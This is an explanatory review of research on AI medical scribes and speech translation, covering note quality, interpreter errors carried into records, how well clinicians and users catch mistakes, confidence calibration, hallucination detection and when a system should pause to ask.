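In the largest direct comparison, clinicians' notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes on all five simulated primary care visits. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration recorded the visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who or what had written them.

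The gap between human and AI notes varied by visit. For a visit about back pain, people averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news site. The averages were 42.2 and 34.8 for chest pain, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a heart failure follow-up, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The human notes also had faults, losing an average of 6 to 12 points on these three visits.

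Some recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had accented speech, one had background noise, and one had speakers wearing masks, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors. The gap was wider for the visits with noise or masks. The clinicians heard the same recordings, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but a doctor in the room would have had a clearer view of what happened.

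In other ways, the conditions favoured the people, who could concentrate on writing one note from a recording, while a doctor in a clinic may write it from memory after seeing several more patients. The scoring method is also less precise than the averages suggest. *One note in three* cites an earlier study in which two people scored the same 220 emergency department notes with the original version of this scale. The correlation between their scores was only 0.07, so one person's score was almost no help in predicting the other's. Using several raters reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

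Other studies had less one-sided results. In the comparison of record summaries, raters preferred the AI's version in 25 of 70 cases, often because the clinician's version lacked detail. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. Most of the researchers worked at Suki, which makes the scribe they tested. Physicians don't usually invent facts in a fifth of their notes, so the raters may have counted any detail that wasn't said aloud as a hallucination, even if the physician had seen it.

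Doctors often leave out the same details that AI-written notes do. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. Six physicians had written their own notes for the same cases, and 21 of the 36 relevant notes left out the same item as the AI. Counting every missing item as an AI error would therefore include choices that most of these doctors also made.

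A clinic deciding whether to buy an AI scribe is choosing between notes that doctors write themselves and AI drafts that doctors have corrected. None of the scribe studies above compares the two, although the physicians in the emergency department study wrote both kinds.

### When a scribe listens to an interpreter

AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into a patient's permanent record. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues scripted five scenes in which an English-speaking clinician treats a Spanish-speaking patient through an interpreter, and included 20 deliberate interpreting errors. Three medical students acted out the scenes, and in August 2025 two commercial scribes wrote notes from the recordings. One scribe's notes contained 11 of the 20 errors, and the other's contained 12.

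| Interpreting error | First scribe | Second scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Changed something | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Added something | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Error in the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Error in the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Errors in interpreting the patient's words were much more likely to reach the note than errors in interpreting the clinician's. The scribes may have relied mainly on the English, which was the interpreter's faulty version when the patient spoke but the original when the clinician spoke. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first scribe twice recovered a detail from the patient's Spanish. In one case, the interpreter left out a child's wheezing and the scribe still recorded it.

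An interpreter and a scribe can together produce a false record that seems right to everyone. In one scene, the clinician asked in English whether the patient had noticed black stools or bright red blood in the stool. Both can be signs of bleeding, but from different parts of the gut. The interpreter asked only about bright red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had neither.

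The clinician would have no reason to question this, because she asked about both and heard "no". The patient answered truthfully and doesn't know that half the question was missing. Only the interpreter heard both versions, and an interpreter who hasn't noticed the omission can't correct it. If the clinic had used an app instead, nobody in the room would have understood both versions. The next doctor would read that the patient had no black stools, when the patient never heard the question about them.

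A correct note can hide an interpreting error. In another scene, the clinician told the patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Both scribes wrote "every six hours", so Rabotin and colleagues did not count the error as having reached the notes. But the patient would leave believing the limit was 12 tablets a day instead of 8, and anyone who checked the note would see the right instruction. For a steroid cream, the second scribe also recorded a 10-day limit that the interpreter had never passed on.

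The study was small, and the scripts contained far more errors than a typical conversation, so it doesn't show how many real notes are affected. The totals also depend on how the researchers classified unusual cases such as the one about black stools. Excluding notes that wrongly ruled out a symptom would lower the scribes' totals from 11 and 12 repeated errors to 9 and 11.

### What does the person who signs the note catch?

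The usual assurance about all these errors is that a professional reads and signs the draft. *One note in three* explains that regulation in Great Britain also depends on this review, because regulators there don't treat a scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review.

None of the scribe audits above measured what share of errors doctors catch when they review the drafts, so the audits don't show how much protection the review gives. Measuring that share would require identifying the errors in the drafts and then checking which ones remained in the signed notes. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on scribes' notes after clinicians have edited them.

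In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, physicians counted the errors in their own drafts, so the 5.3% of drafts with a potentially serious error are only those where they noticed one. Any errors they overlooked would make the drafts look better than they were. The physicians were also volunteers who had been asked to look for problems, and they may have read these drafts more carefully than usual.

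Edit records show that doctors do correct real mistakes in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% involved symptoms and 27% involved medicines. Only about 7% involved tone or how certain a statement sounded. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

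"One pump" is an odd dose for that drug. If the draft had contained a plausible wrong dose, such as 750 mg, and the clinician had missed it, the draft and the final note would match. Guo and colleagues' method can't distinguish a missed error from a correct sentence. They also selected only notes that clinicians had edited.

Physicians change many drafts very little. At Davis, they typically changed 9% of the AI's words, but averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. These differences could reflect how carefully the physicians read, how much they cared about style, or how well the scribe suited their specialty. Physicians made no edits to 14.9% of the 960 drafts with editing data, though an unedited draft may have had no errors.

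British GPs also gave mixed answers in a survey for *Ambient AI in primary care*. Of 141 GPs who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in between 10% and 30% of the documentation, not counting any they missed. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, while 16% said they corrected 10% or less.

In the emergency department study, six physicians edited the same draft, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the false details, and the least experienced one left them in. This shows that a doctor can miss such an error, but one error and six physicians are too few to estimate how often that happens.

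More evidence comes from dictation, where a doctor speaks the note aloud and software types it. *For the record*, a research review, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a doctor checking a dictated note has an advantage because she composed the text herself. Anderson and colleagues cite studies that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes from dictation software. They also cite a simulation in which doctors editing AI-drafted replies to patients often missed errors that mattered.

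One company's results suggest that clinicians may notice fewer errors in an AI scribe's notes than a systematic check does. Fox's team reports that an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the company's AI notes, while clinicians working without its help flagged 6.2%. We can't tell from these counts alone whether the clinicians overlooked many errors or saw them and thought they didn't matter.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors for the doctor signing a note to catch. Biro and colleagues explain that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement when reading the note, but has to remember the visit to notice that something is missing. A doctor who reviews several notes at the end of a clinic may no longer remember which patient mentioned losing weight. AI systems that check notes also have trouble catching omissions.

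Time pressure makes careful review harder. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. At that rate, editing notes for 20 patients takes an hour and a half, although writing them from scratch would also take time. Clinics buy scribes largely to save time, and managers may use the time saved to book more patients. Fox's team reports that participants at a workshop run by the British medicines regulator were also concerned that clinicians may check less as a product proves reliable. If so, users of a more accurate scribe could miss a larger share of its errors, even if it makes fewer of them.

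Ontario gave doctors guidelines for reviewing drafts but did not require them to confirm in the software that they had done so. The Auditor General recommended that AI scribes require this confirmation, which would discourage doctors from filing notes unread and show who had accepted each one. But the clinician in the stool example could read the whole note and still confirm it in good faith, because it matches what she remembers.

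## Do the people in the conversation notice?

People who talk through machine interpreting often miss their own misunderstandings. For *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025) recorded video calls in which each person spoke their own language and read a live translation of what the other said. Whisper translated the speech into English, and a second model translated the English into the reader's language.

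Two annotators then read English versions of 14 two-person calls, each planned to last half an hour, and marked every apparent misunderstanding. They also noted its likely cause and whether the speakers seemed to notice it soon afterwards, for example by asking for clarification. They marked 222 misunderstandings, and in 42.9% of them the speakers showed no sign of noticing.

The annotators attributed 36.5% of the misunderstandings to errors in translation or speech recognition. Another 19.4% came from technical problems such as a poor connection, and 14.4% from the delay before the translation appeared. The remaining 29.7% could have happened between two people speaking the same language, such as when one person mentioned something the other had never heard of.

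The 42.9% covers all four causes together, so it doesn't show how many translation errors went unnoticed. Translation errors caused about 81 of the 222 misunderstandings, and about 95 of the 222 went unrecognised, so the speakers could have noticed anywhere from none to all of the translation errors.

The total of 222 may also include some misunderstandings twice, because both annotators read 11 of the calls and Čechovič and colleagues added their counts together. On average, an annotator found about nine misunderstandings per call.

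Most of the participants came from the researchers' own circle, and many could have spoken English to each other but agreed not to. In the nine calls with a Czech speaker, 36% of misunderstandings went unrecognised, compared with 53% in the other five. Čechovič and colleagues suggest this is because many of the Czech calls were between a professor and his students, who had a lot of shared knowledge. A doctor and a new patient have much less, so they may miss more of their misunderstandings.

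The annotators probably missed some silent errors. They read a corrected English version of what each person said, not the translation the other person saw on the screen, so they could detect a translation error mainly when the reply didn't fit. If someone said "fifteen" and the other person read "fifty" and answered "okay", the annotators would have seen nothing wrong. But speakers may have noticed some of the "unrecognised" misunderstandings and let them pass. The study had no calls with a human interpreter, so it can't show whether people would have noticed more with one.

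### How people normally catch a misunderstanding

In everyday conversation, people ask each other to clear something up very often. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied about 48 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, and found such a request about once every 1.4 minutes. Linguists call the request and the answer to it "repair". The requests were of three main types in every language:

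- "Huh?" shows that there is a problem but not what it is.
- "Who?" asks about one part of what the speaker said.
- "She had a boy?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

Nearly half of the requests repeated some or all of the speaker's words.

A speaker can also catch a misunderstanding without being asked, because the reply shows how the listener understood the message. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) explains that the speaker can then correct the listener before anyone acts on the mistake. If you ask a colleague to book a table for Tuesday and she replies "Thursday's fine", you can correct her immediately.

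A plausible mistranslation can get past both checks. Suppose a nurse says "take fifteen milligrams" and the patient hears "take fifty milligrams" in her own language. The sentence makes sense, so she has no reason to say "huh?". She says "okay", which fits either dose, so the nurse has no reason to correct her. In the Kansas traffic stop, "yeah, yeah go" reassured Trooper Wolting in the same way.

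If the patient had asked "fifty?", the nurse would probably have caught the error, as long as the app translated the number back correctly. But people usually ask this kind of question when they are already unsure.

The system can also create false signs of agreement. Some of Čechovič and colleagues' participants complained that it produced short affirmative sentences in response to any sound. If a listener who hasn't understood a question coughs, and the cough appears on the other person's screen as "yes", the listener seems to have answered. Participants also reported that the system turned some questions into statements, so the other person might not recognize a request for clarification.

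Hesitation is another useful clue. A patient who says "two, no, three tablets" may not be sure how many she takes, and a doctor who hears this might check. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) reports that when current systems fail to preserve a hesitation or self-correction, they typically leave it out. The doctor would then get only "three tablets", with no sign that the patient hesitated.

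Delay makes replies harder to interpret. *Repair* explains that listeners usually ask for clarification in the next turn, so it is clear which sentence they mean. In the recorded calls, people sometimes replied to the last sentence on their screen after the other person had said something else. After this has happened a few times, a speaker who gets an odd reply may think it is late and not suspect a translation error.

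### People miss nonsense in their own language too

People don't always notice even when a reply makes no sense. For *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by text message about a cartoon for 15 minutes. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected them to students discussing a different cartoon. Everyone wrote in English, and most participants received at least one message about a person or object that wasn't in their cartoon.

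Afterwards, 13 of 34 students (38%) thought all the messages had come from their partner. The true share who noticed nothing may be higher. In chats without switching, 6 of 20 students also said they had received a stranger's messages, so some of the students who gave the right answer had probably guessed. The switching was much easier to find for people who were looking for it. Four other people who read the transcripts knowing what to look for correctly identified 35 of the 40 chats with switching.

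Galantucci and Roberts suggest that people expect a reply to be relevant, so they look for an interpretation that makes it relevant. Asking for clarification can also be socially awkward. Users of machine interpreting may be even more forgiving, because they expect slightly strange wording.

People also overestimate how much they have understood. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Geipel and colleagues asked 120 native Mandarin speakers to say ambiguous phrases, such as "What have you been up to?", in a way that conveyed one of four meanings, for example suspicion or friendly interest. Americans who knew no Chinese listened to the recordings while looking at an English version of each phrase and its four possible meanings, much like someone reading translated captions while hearing the speaker.

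The Americans thought they had identified the right meaning 65% of the time, but they were right only 35% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%. When the speaker and the listener both believed the listener had understood, they were wrong 58% of the time. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

Even listeners who shared the speaker's language overestimated how much they understood. Chinese listeners thought they had understood 85% of the phrases but had understood 44%. These figures are probably worse than in a normal conversation, because the phrases were deliberately ambiguous and the listeners couldn't ask questions. But Lau and colleagues also cite a study of real handovers between junior hospital doctors, who could ask questions. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the information that the departing doctor considered most important, yet the doctors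 thought the handovers had gone well.

Knowing a little of the speaker's language, or a similar one, can add to the false confidence. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intentions more when they listened to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect. The reverse was true for Mandarin speakers.

### How do users judge a translation?

Users of speech translation reject much of what they get. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), users rated only about half of more than 1,750 interactions as usable, across four systems in healthcare and everyday situations. But these ratings reflect what users perceived, so a translation with an unnoticed error could still count as usable.

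To find out which errors people notice, researchers have to know where the errors are. At a language museum in Washington, DC, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each visitor read four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation. For each one, they rated the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and said how confident they were. The second and third translations contained errors, and each visitor saw only one of three types:

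| Type of error | What the Spanish meant | The English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | I looked at the children's books in the library room | I looked at the children's bros in the library room |
| Wrong meaning, but the right picture is still the better match | I went up to the third floor | Take it to the third floor |
| Wrong meaning that points to the wrong picture | There were several small screens | There were several girls in glasses |

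The 36 visitors with good Spanish rated all three types of error lower than correct translations. The 353 who knew some Spanish marked down only the awkward wording. The 63 who knew no Spanish didn't reliably mark down any of the three, even though native English speakers had spotted the awkward wording in an earlier check. With only about 20 visitors in this last group for each type of error, the study could have missed a modest difference.

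Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when it matched the translation, but the type of error had no clear effect on their confidence. A visitor misled by the translation into looking for girls in glasses was about as sure of her choice as one who had read a correct translation.

Xiao and colleagues think visitors who couldn't read Spanish relied on the translation because they had no way to assess it and nothing else to go on, not because they trusted it blindly. Visitors who had chosen the wrong picture because of an error were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but the comparison didn't help those who couldn't read Spanish well.

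The study used short written messages, and its participants faced no real consequences. They were visitors to a language museum, who may read more carefully than most people. People in a spoken conversation also have less time to examine each sentence.

These results partly support Martindale and Carpuat's 2018 survey, which found that clumsy wording damages trust more than wrong meaning does. But in that survey, trust recovered as soon as people saw a good translation again. Martindale and Carpuat also didn't check whether seeing the correct version after a misleading translation made people realize they had been misled.

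Visitors to the museum did find out, because the researchers told them after each choice whether it was right. At the end, they rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 for visitors whose translations had harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 where the errors pointed to the wrong picture, and 2.81 where the wording was awkward. The differences are small, but they suggest that people are less willing to reuse a system once a wrong meaning has led them to a wrong choice. In a clinic, the harm may come days later, and the patient may never connect it with the translation.

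### Does experience help?

People can learn to catch more errors, but mostly if they already know some of the speaker's language. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game with 45 players, who listened to 16 short French passages and read Whisper's English translations. Players could send any sentence to a "professional translator", which replaced it with a correct version. A computer program then had to answer a question about each passage from the English text alone.

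A right answer was worth up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence the player sent. A player who didn't send the sentence that caused a wrong answer lost 6 points. Sending everything earned nothing, so players had to work out which errors mattered.

In 11 of the 16 passages, a translation error led the program to the wrong answer, so a player who sent nothing would have got 5 of the 16 right, or 31%. The 15 players who worked without extra help averaged 65%, or about 10 right answers, which suggests that they fixed about half of the 11 errors. Those who spoke fluent French got 70%, which suggests that they fixed roughly six, but there were only five of these players.

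These players knew that errors were common and had a reason to look for them. They could also study each sentence before deciding. People in a real conversation have other things to think about, so they would probably catch fewer than half of the errors.

Over the course of the game, players with intermediate or fluent French got better at choosing which sentences to send. Players with basic French didn't, and tended to send more sentences to be safe. Thirty of the players had extra help, either a French transcript or highlighted errors, so these trends don't show how much people would learn on their own.

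Players learned fastest to spot incomplete or unnatural English, and errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. Players with less French dealt relatively well with rare words and names from the start. The hardest pattern to learn was that Whisper made more mistakes in passages about sport than in passages about science. A sports passage could be in smooth, complete English, so players had to remember earlier sports passages to know they should trust it less.

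Practice may therefore help people least with the errors that are already hardest to notice. The game also gave players points for each passage, while people who use an interpreting app rarely find out which translations were wrong. Someone who has used an app for a year without an obvious problem may have had good translations, or may have missed the bad ones.

### Could software listen for misunderstandings?

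If an outsider can find misunderstandings that speakers miss, software could too. Čechovič and colleagues tested this by asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the misunderstandings in the text of their calls. They report that it found 77% of the real misunderstandings (its recall) and that 47% of its warnings were right (its precision). At those rates, it would give about 164 warnings (77 ÷ 0.47) for every 100 real misunderstandings, and about 87 of those warnings would be false alarms.

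But the paper seems to have swapped precision and recall. According to its counts, Gemini found 122 misunderstandings that the annotators agreed with, missed 137, and gave 36 warnings that the annotators rejected. Recall is therefore 122 ÷ (122 + 137), or 47%, and precision is 122 ÷ (122 + 36), or 77%.

| For every 100 real misunderstandings | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the percentages in the paper's text | 77 | 23 | 87 |
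| Using the paper's counts | 47 | 53 | 14 |

The counts are more likely to be right. Čechovič and colleagues say that Gemini often reported a single misunderstanding in a long passage where the annotators had found several, which would make it miss many misunderstandings.

A detector with 87 false alarms would interrupt people so often that they might start ignoring it. With 14, its alerts would usually be right, but it would miss more than half of the misunderstandings, and users might take the absence of an alert to mean that they had understood each other.

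Even the number of false alarms is uncertain, because in five of the calls one annotator rejected four of Gemini's warnings and the other accepted them all. Newer models would probably do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from 2024. But Gemini read each call after it had finished, so it could use later remarks to recognise an earlier misunderstanding, whereas a live detector would have to warn the nurse about a wrong dose before the patient left.

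## Can the system tell when it is wrong?

A system that interprets or transcribes live speech has no correct version to compare its output with, so it can only estimate how likely a mistake is. Developers mainly do this by using the probabilities the system assigns to its own words, comparing several outputs, training a separate model to predict quality, or using a language model to rate the result. Each method catches some errors, but all four can miss the same plausible mistake.

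### Word probabilities

At each step, a speech recogniser gives a score to every item in its vocabulary of words and parts of words. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of an item = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all items

A speech recognition model's confidence score is the probability it assigns to each word or part of a word it writes. When a word has several parts, *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) averages their scores. Translation models produce probabilities in much the same way.

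Low confidence scores often point to real mistakes, such as a garbled name. But a wrong word can also score well if the context makes it likely. In the example of the nurse in the noisy room, the recogniser wrote "fifty" instead of "fifteen" with a confidence of 0.75.

Missing words have no score, so Jia and Van hamme left them out of their tests. If a recogniser drops the "not" from "do not take this with alcohol", every remaining word can still have a high score.

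### What should 80% confidence mean?

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right. About 80% of the words with a score of 80% should be correct.

Suppose a recogniser writes 1,000 words. It gives 950 of them a confidence of 98%, and 931 of these (98%) are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 80%, but only 30 (60%) are right. Researchers summarise such gaps in two ways:

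- The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of words. Here it is (950 × 0 + 50 × 20) ÷ 1,000, or 1 percentage point.
- The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, here 20 points.

The average looks excellent, but the scores are misleading for the 50 doubtful words, which a user would most want to check.

Jia and Van hamme tried to correct such scores with a very small neural network, which uses each word's rank against the alternatives and the scores of the words around it. The table shows the calibration gaps before and after the correction, in percentage points.

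| Recordings | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 1.7 → 0.4 | 17.9 → 8.2 |
| Dinner parties | 10.8 → 3.4 | 23.6 → 7.5 |
| Volunteers reading aloud, correction trained on audiobooks | 23.8 → 18.6 | 47.2 → 32.8 |
| Volunteers reading aloud, correction trained on similar recordings | 23.8 → 2.3 | 47.2 → 12.2 |

A company that calibrates its product on clean recordings can't assume that the scores will be reliable in a clinic. The recogniser in this study was small and got 46% of the volunteers' words wrong, so the gaps for current commercial products could be quite different.

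Good calibration is also not enough to find errors. A system that gives every word a confidence score of 95%, and gets 95% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which words are wrong.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a medium-sized version of Whisper in heavy artificial noise and found that 11.1% of its output was wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7. Their correction lowered this to 6.6% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.6 to 3.6 percentage points. But the corrected scores were hardly any better at separating right words from wrong ones. The system would still miss about 28% of the wrong words and flag about 28% of the right ones if the threshold were set to make those two rates equal.

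### Confident inventions

Word probabilities are especially poor at catching invented text. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on Whisper's transcripts of the difficult earnings-call clips from *HALAS*. They gave each detector an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

Whisper's built-in signals are its average word probability, a measure of repetition and its estimated probability that nobody is speaking. A detector that used all three had an F1 score of only 24%. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which judged the transcripts from their text alone, scored 33%.

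The best detector that didn't need a correct transcript was a small network that used the internal activity of Whisper's decoder. It found about two thirds of the clips with invented text, and its F1 score was 62% on one of the paper's two tests and 66% on the other. It did better on longer clips, finding 75% of the inventions in those over eight seconds. When Jasiński and colleagues added two detectors that used the correct transcript, the three together still missed 12% of the inventions. Almost all of these were single words such as "was" or "The".

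Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found signs of hallucination in the part of Whisper that processes audio, before the model writes any text (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). Adjusting the activity in that part reduced the share of non-speech clips for which Whisper large-v3 wrote words from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

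### Disagreement between outputs

Another approach is to produce two or more transcripts or translations, line them up and flag the places where they differ. The outputs can come from different systems, or from one system run more than once with some randomness in its word choice. Koenecke and colleagues used this method to find words in Whisper's transcripts that no one had said.

Agreement is weak evidence when the outputs share a bias. Suppose the nurse's recogniser picks "fifty" with a probability of 0.75 and "fifteen" with a probability of 0.25, and it transcribes the sentence twice. The chances are:

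- 37.5% that the two transcripts differ, which reveals the problem
- 56.25% that both say "fifty"
- 6.25% that both say "fifteen"

The nurse said "fifteen", so when the two transcripts agree, they are wrong nine times out of ten.

Using different systems helps only if they make different mistakes. In Ding's interview, four of the five commercial systems translated Amodei's "march" of progress as the month of March, so most pairs of the five would have agreed on the error.

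### Quality estimation

A quality estimation model learns from human-rated examples to predict how good a translation is, using only the source and the translation. In *HydraQE*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) built one that takes the original English recording and a written translation. They trained it partly on deliberately damaged translations, some missing a sentence and others with unrelated text, because earlier models had trouble with omissions and with fluent translations of something else.

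HydraQE was very good at ranking whole translation systems, scoring 96% on a measure of agreement with human raters. It was much worse at ranking different translations of the same sentence into German or Chinese, where its correlation with the human ratings was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means it agreed with people on the better of two translations about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Quality estimation could therefore help a hospital choose between two interpreting products, but it is a poor basis for warning a patient about a single sentence.

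Many quality estimation models read a transcript instead of listening to the recording, so a recognition error can mislead them. If "fifty" wrongly appears in the transcript and also in the translation, the two match, and the model can give a high score. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on recorded conference talks. When a leading text-based model read Whisper transcripts, which had about 24% of the words wrong, instead of human transcripts, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.28 for German and from 0.36 to 0.29 for Chinese.

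Züfle and colleagues found that models given the recording tend to disregard the audio and focus on the translation, although the audio could in principle reveal that the speaker said "fifteen". They used pairs of translations where only the speaker's voice showed which was right, for example because the grammar depended on the speaker's gender or the meaning depended on a pause. Two existing audio-based models did no better than chance.

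Quality estimation is improving, though. When Züfle and colleagues trained a multimodal language model to use both the recording and a human transcript, the correlation between its scores and human ratings reached 0.50. But this model also failed on the pairs where the voice mattered.

### Why AI judges overlook what is missing

A language model can also act as a judge, using written instructions instead of special training. In one prompt from *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026), the model is given an English sentence and its German translation and must answer in one word whether there is a major error. Judges like this can catch many contradictions and inventions, but they are poor at detecting omissions.

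*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the audit *One note in three*, compared how well AI judges detect missing facts with how well they detect added or altered ones. The researchers corrected medical notes against the consultation transcripts, then removed one fact from each of 293 copies and added or altered something in 202 others. Eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model, then compared each note with its transcript.

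When a note had added or altered content, the judges scored it below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. In practice, a judge has no correct version to compare the note with. Among the judges that gave scores, the best one flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two judges that answered yes or no flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the correct ones.

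This is probably because the judge can check an invented fact against the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. Fox and colleagues tried asking the judge directly about missing information, asking eight times, and having software rewrite the instructions. These changes affected how often the judge flagged a problem, but didn't make it useful for finding omissions.

Splitting the question "is anything missing?" into smaller questions did help. One system first lists the important facts, usually about 39, from the transcript alone. It then grades how serious each one is, looks for each in the note, and flags the note if a critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, and 39.7% of those missing a critical fact, while wrongly flagging 2.7% of correct notes. Its warnings name the missing fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, so a doctor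 knows what to check.

A version that costs about a tenth as much puts the same procedure into a single prompt and lets the model reason at greater length. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the correct notes. But it outputs only a score, so the doctor would have to reread the whole note.

The system has to act on individual facts because the average is only slightly lower for notes with an omission. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

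Both methods still missed most omissions. They did worst when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, one method caught none and the other caught 4. These omissions may matter less, but a doctor who looks only under the usual heading would miss the fact.

The cheaper version's threshold also failed on real scribes' notes. It flagged any note scoring below 10 out of 10, which included 44% of the notes in which the audit's panel had confirmed no error. Some of these may have had real omissions that the strict panel dismissed. Even so, a clinic would have to set its own threshold using its own notes.

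People miss omissions too, but not more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages containing deliberate errors and caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the factual errors.

### ChatGPT as a marker of interpreting

Asking a language model for a list of specific omissions can work well at first. In *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*, Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o human-corrected transcripts of short English speeches and their Polish interpretations. They compared its list of omissions with one made by two trained evaluators. In the first trials, F1 scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.90, close to the 0.86 between the two evaluators on a sample covering all types of error.

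ChatGPT's results got worse as it processed more texts. When it processed them one at a time, it found on average between 35% and 48% of the omissions that the evaluators had found, depending on the speech. With repeated requests, the overlap with the evaluators' findings sometimes fell below 10%. Giving it 40 texts at once produced unusable results, and a customised version generated sentences that were in neither the speech nor the interpretation. In one case, an interpreter had replaced type 2 diabetes with a vague reference to being in a risk group, and ChatGPT's output described the health risk as correctly stated.

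ChatGPT found some errors that the evaluators missed, so it could be useful as a second reader. The tests took place in 2025, and newer models may be more consistent. But a company that checks a judge on a few examples and then runs it on thousands could get much worse results than it expects.

### Why most warnings can be false

Even a fairly good detector gives mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of an interpreting app's sentences are wrong. A detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the correct sentences. In 1,000 sentences, the results would be:

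| | Wrong sentences | Correct sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No warning | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings are right, or about 14%. In a consultation with 100 sentences, the app would interrupt about 11 times, but only once or twice for a real error. At ten seconds each, the interruptions would add almost two minutes. The doctor and patient might soon start dismissing warnings, including the one about the wrong dose. For half the warnings to be right, the detector could flag at most 1.6% of correct sentences.

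The same detector would be much more useful with a worse translator. Google Translate's voice app made medically significant errors in a third of the passages that Feinberg and colleagues tested. At that error rate, 80% of the detector's warnings would be correct. As translation improves, a larger share of the warnings will be false unless detectors improve too.

Many tests understate the share of warnings that would be false in ordinary use, because researchers deliberately include a lot of errors. Jasiński and colleagues' figures imply that their detector, which uses the system's internal activity, wrongly flagged about 9% of the clips without invented text. If only 2% of clips contained inventions, about 13% of its warnings would be right. That share might be higher in practice, because ordinary clips are easier than the test clips.

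### When should the system stop and ask?

Abstention means that a system declines to give an answer or asks the speaker to repeat something. The person setting it up has to choose how uncertain the system must be before it abstains. A lower threshold catches more errors but interrupts more often. When Fox and colleagues extended their list-based check from critical facts to less important ones, the share of notes with an omission that it caught rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the share of correct notes that it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 35.7%.

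The best threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. If asking always fixes the problem, the system should ask when

chance of an error > cost of an interruption ÷ harm from the error

Suppose a wrong dose is as bad as 50 needless interruptions. The system should then ask whenever the chance of an error is above 2%. For a remark about the weather, an error might be only twice as bad as an interruption, so the threshold would be 50%. With a confidence of 0.75, the chance of an error is 25%, so the system should ask about the dose but not about the weather.

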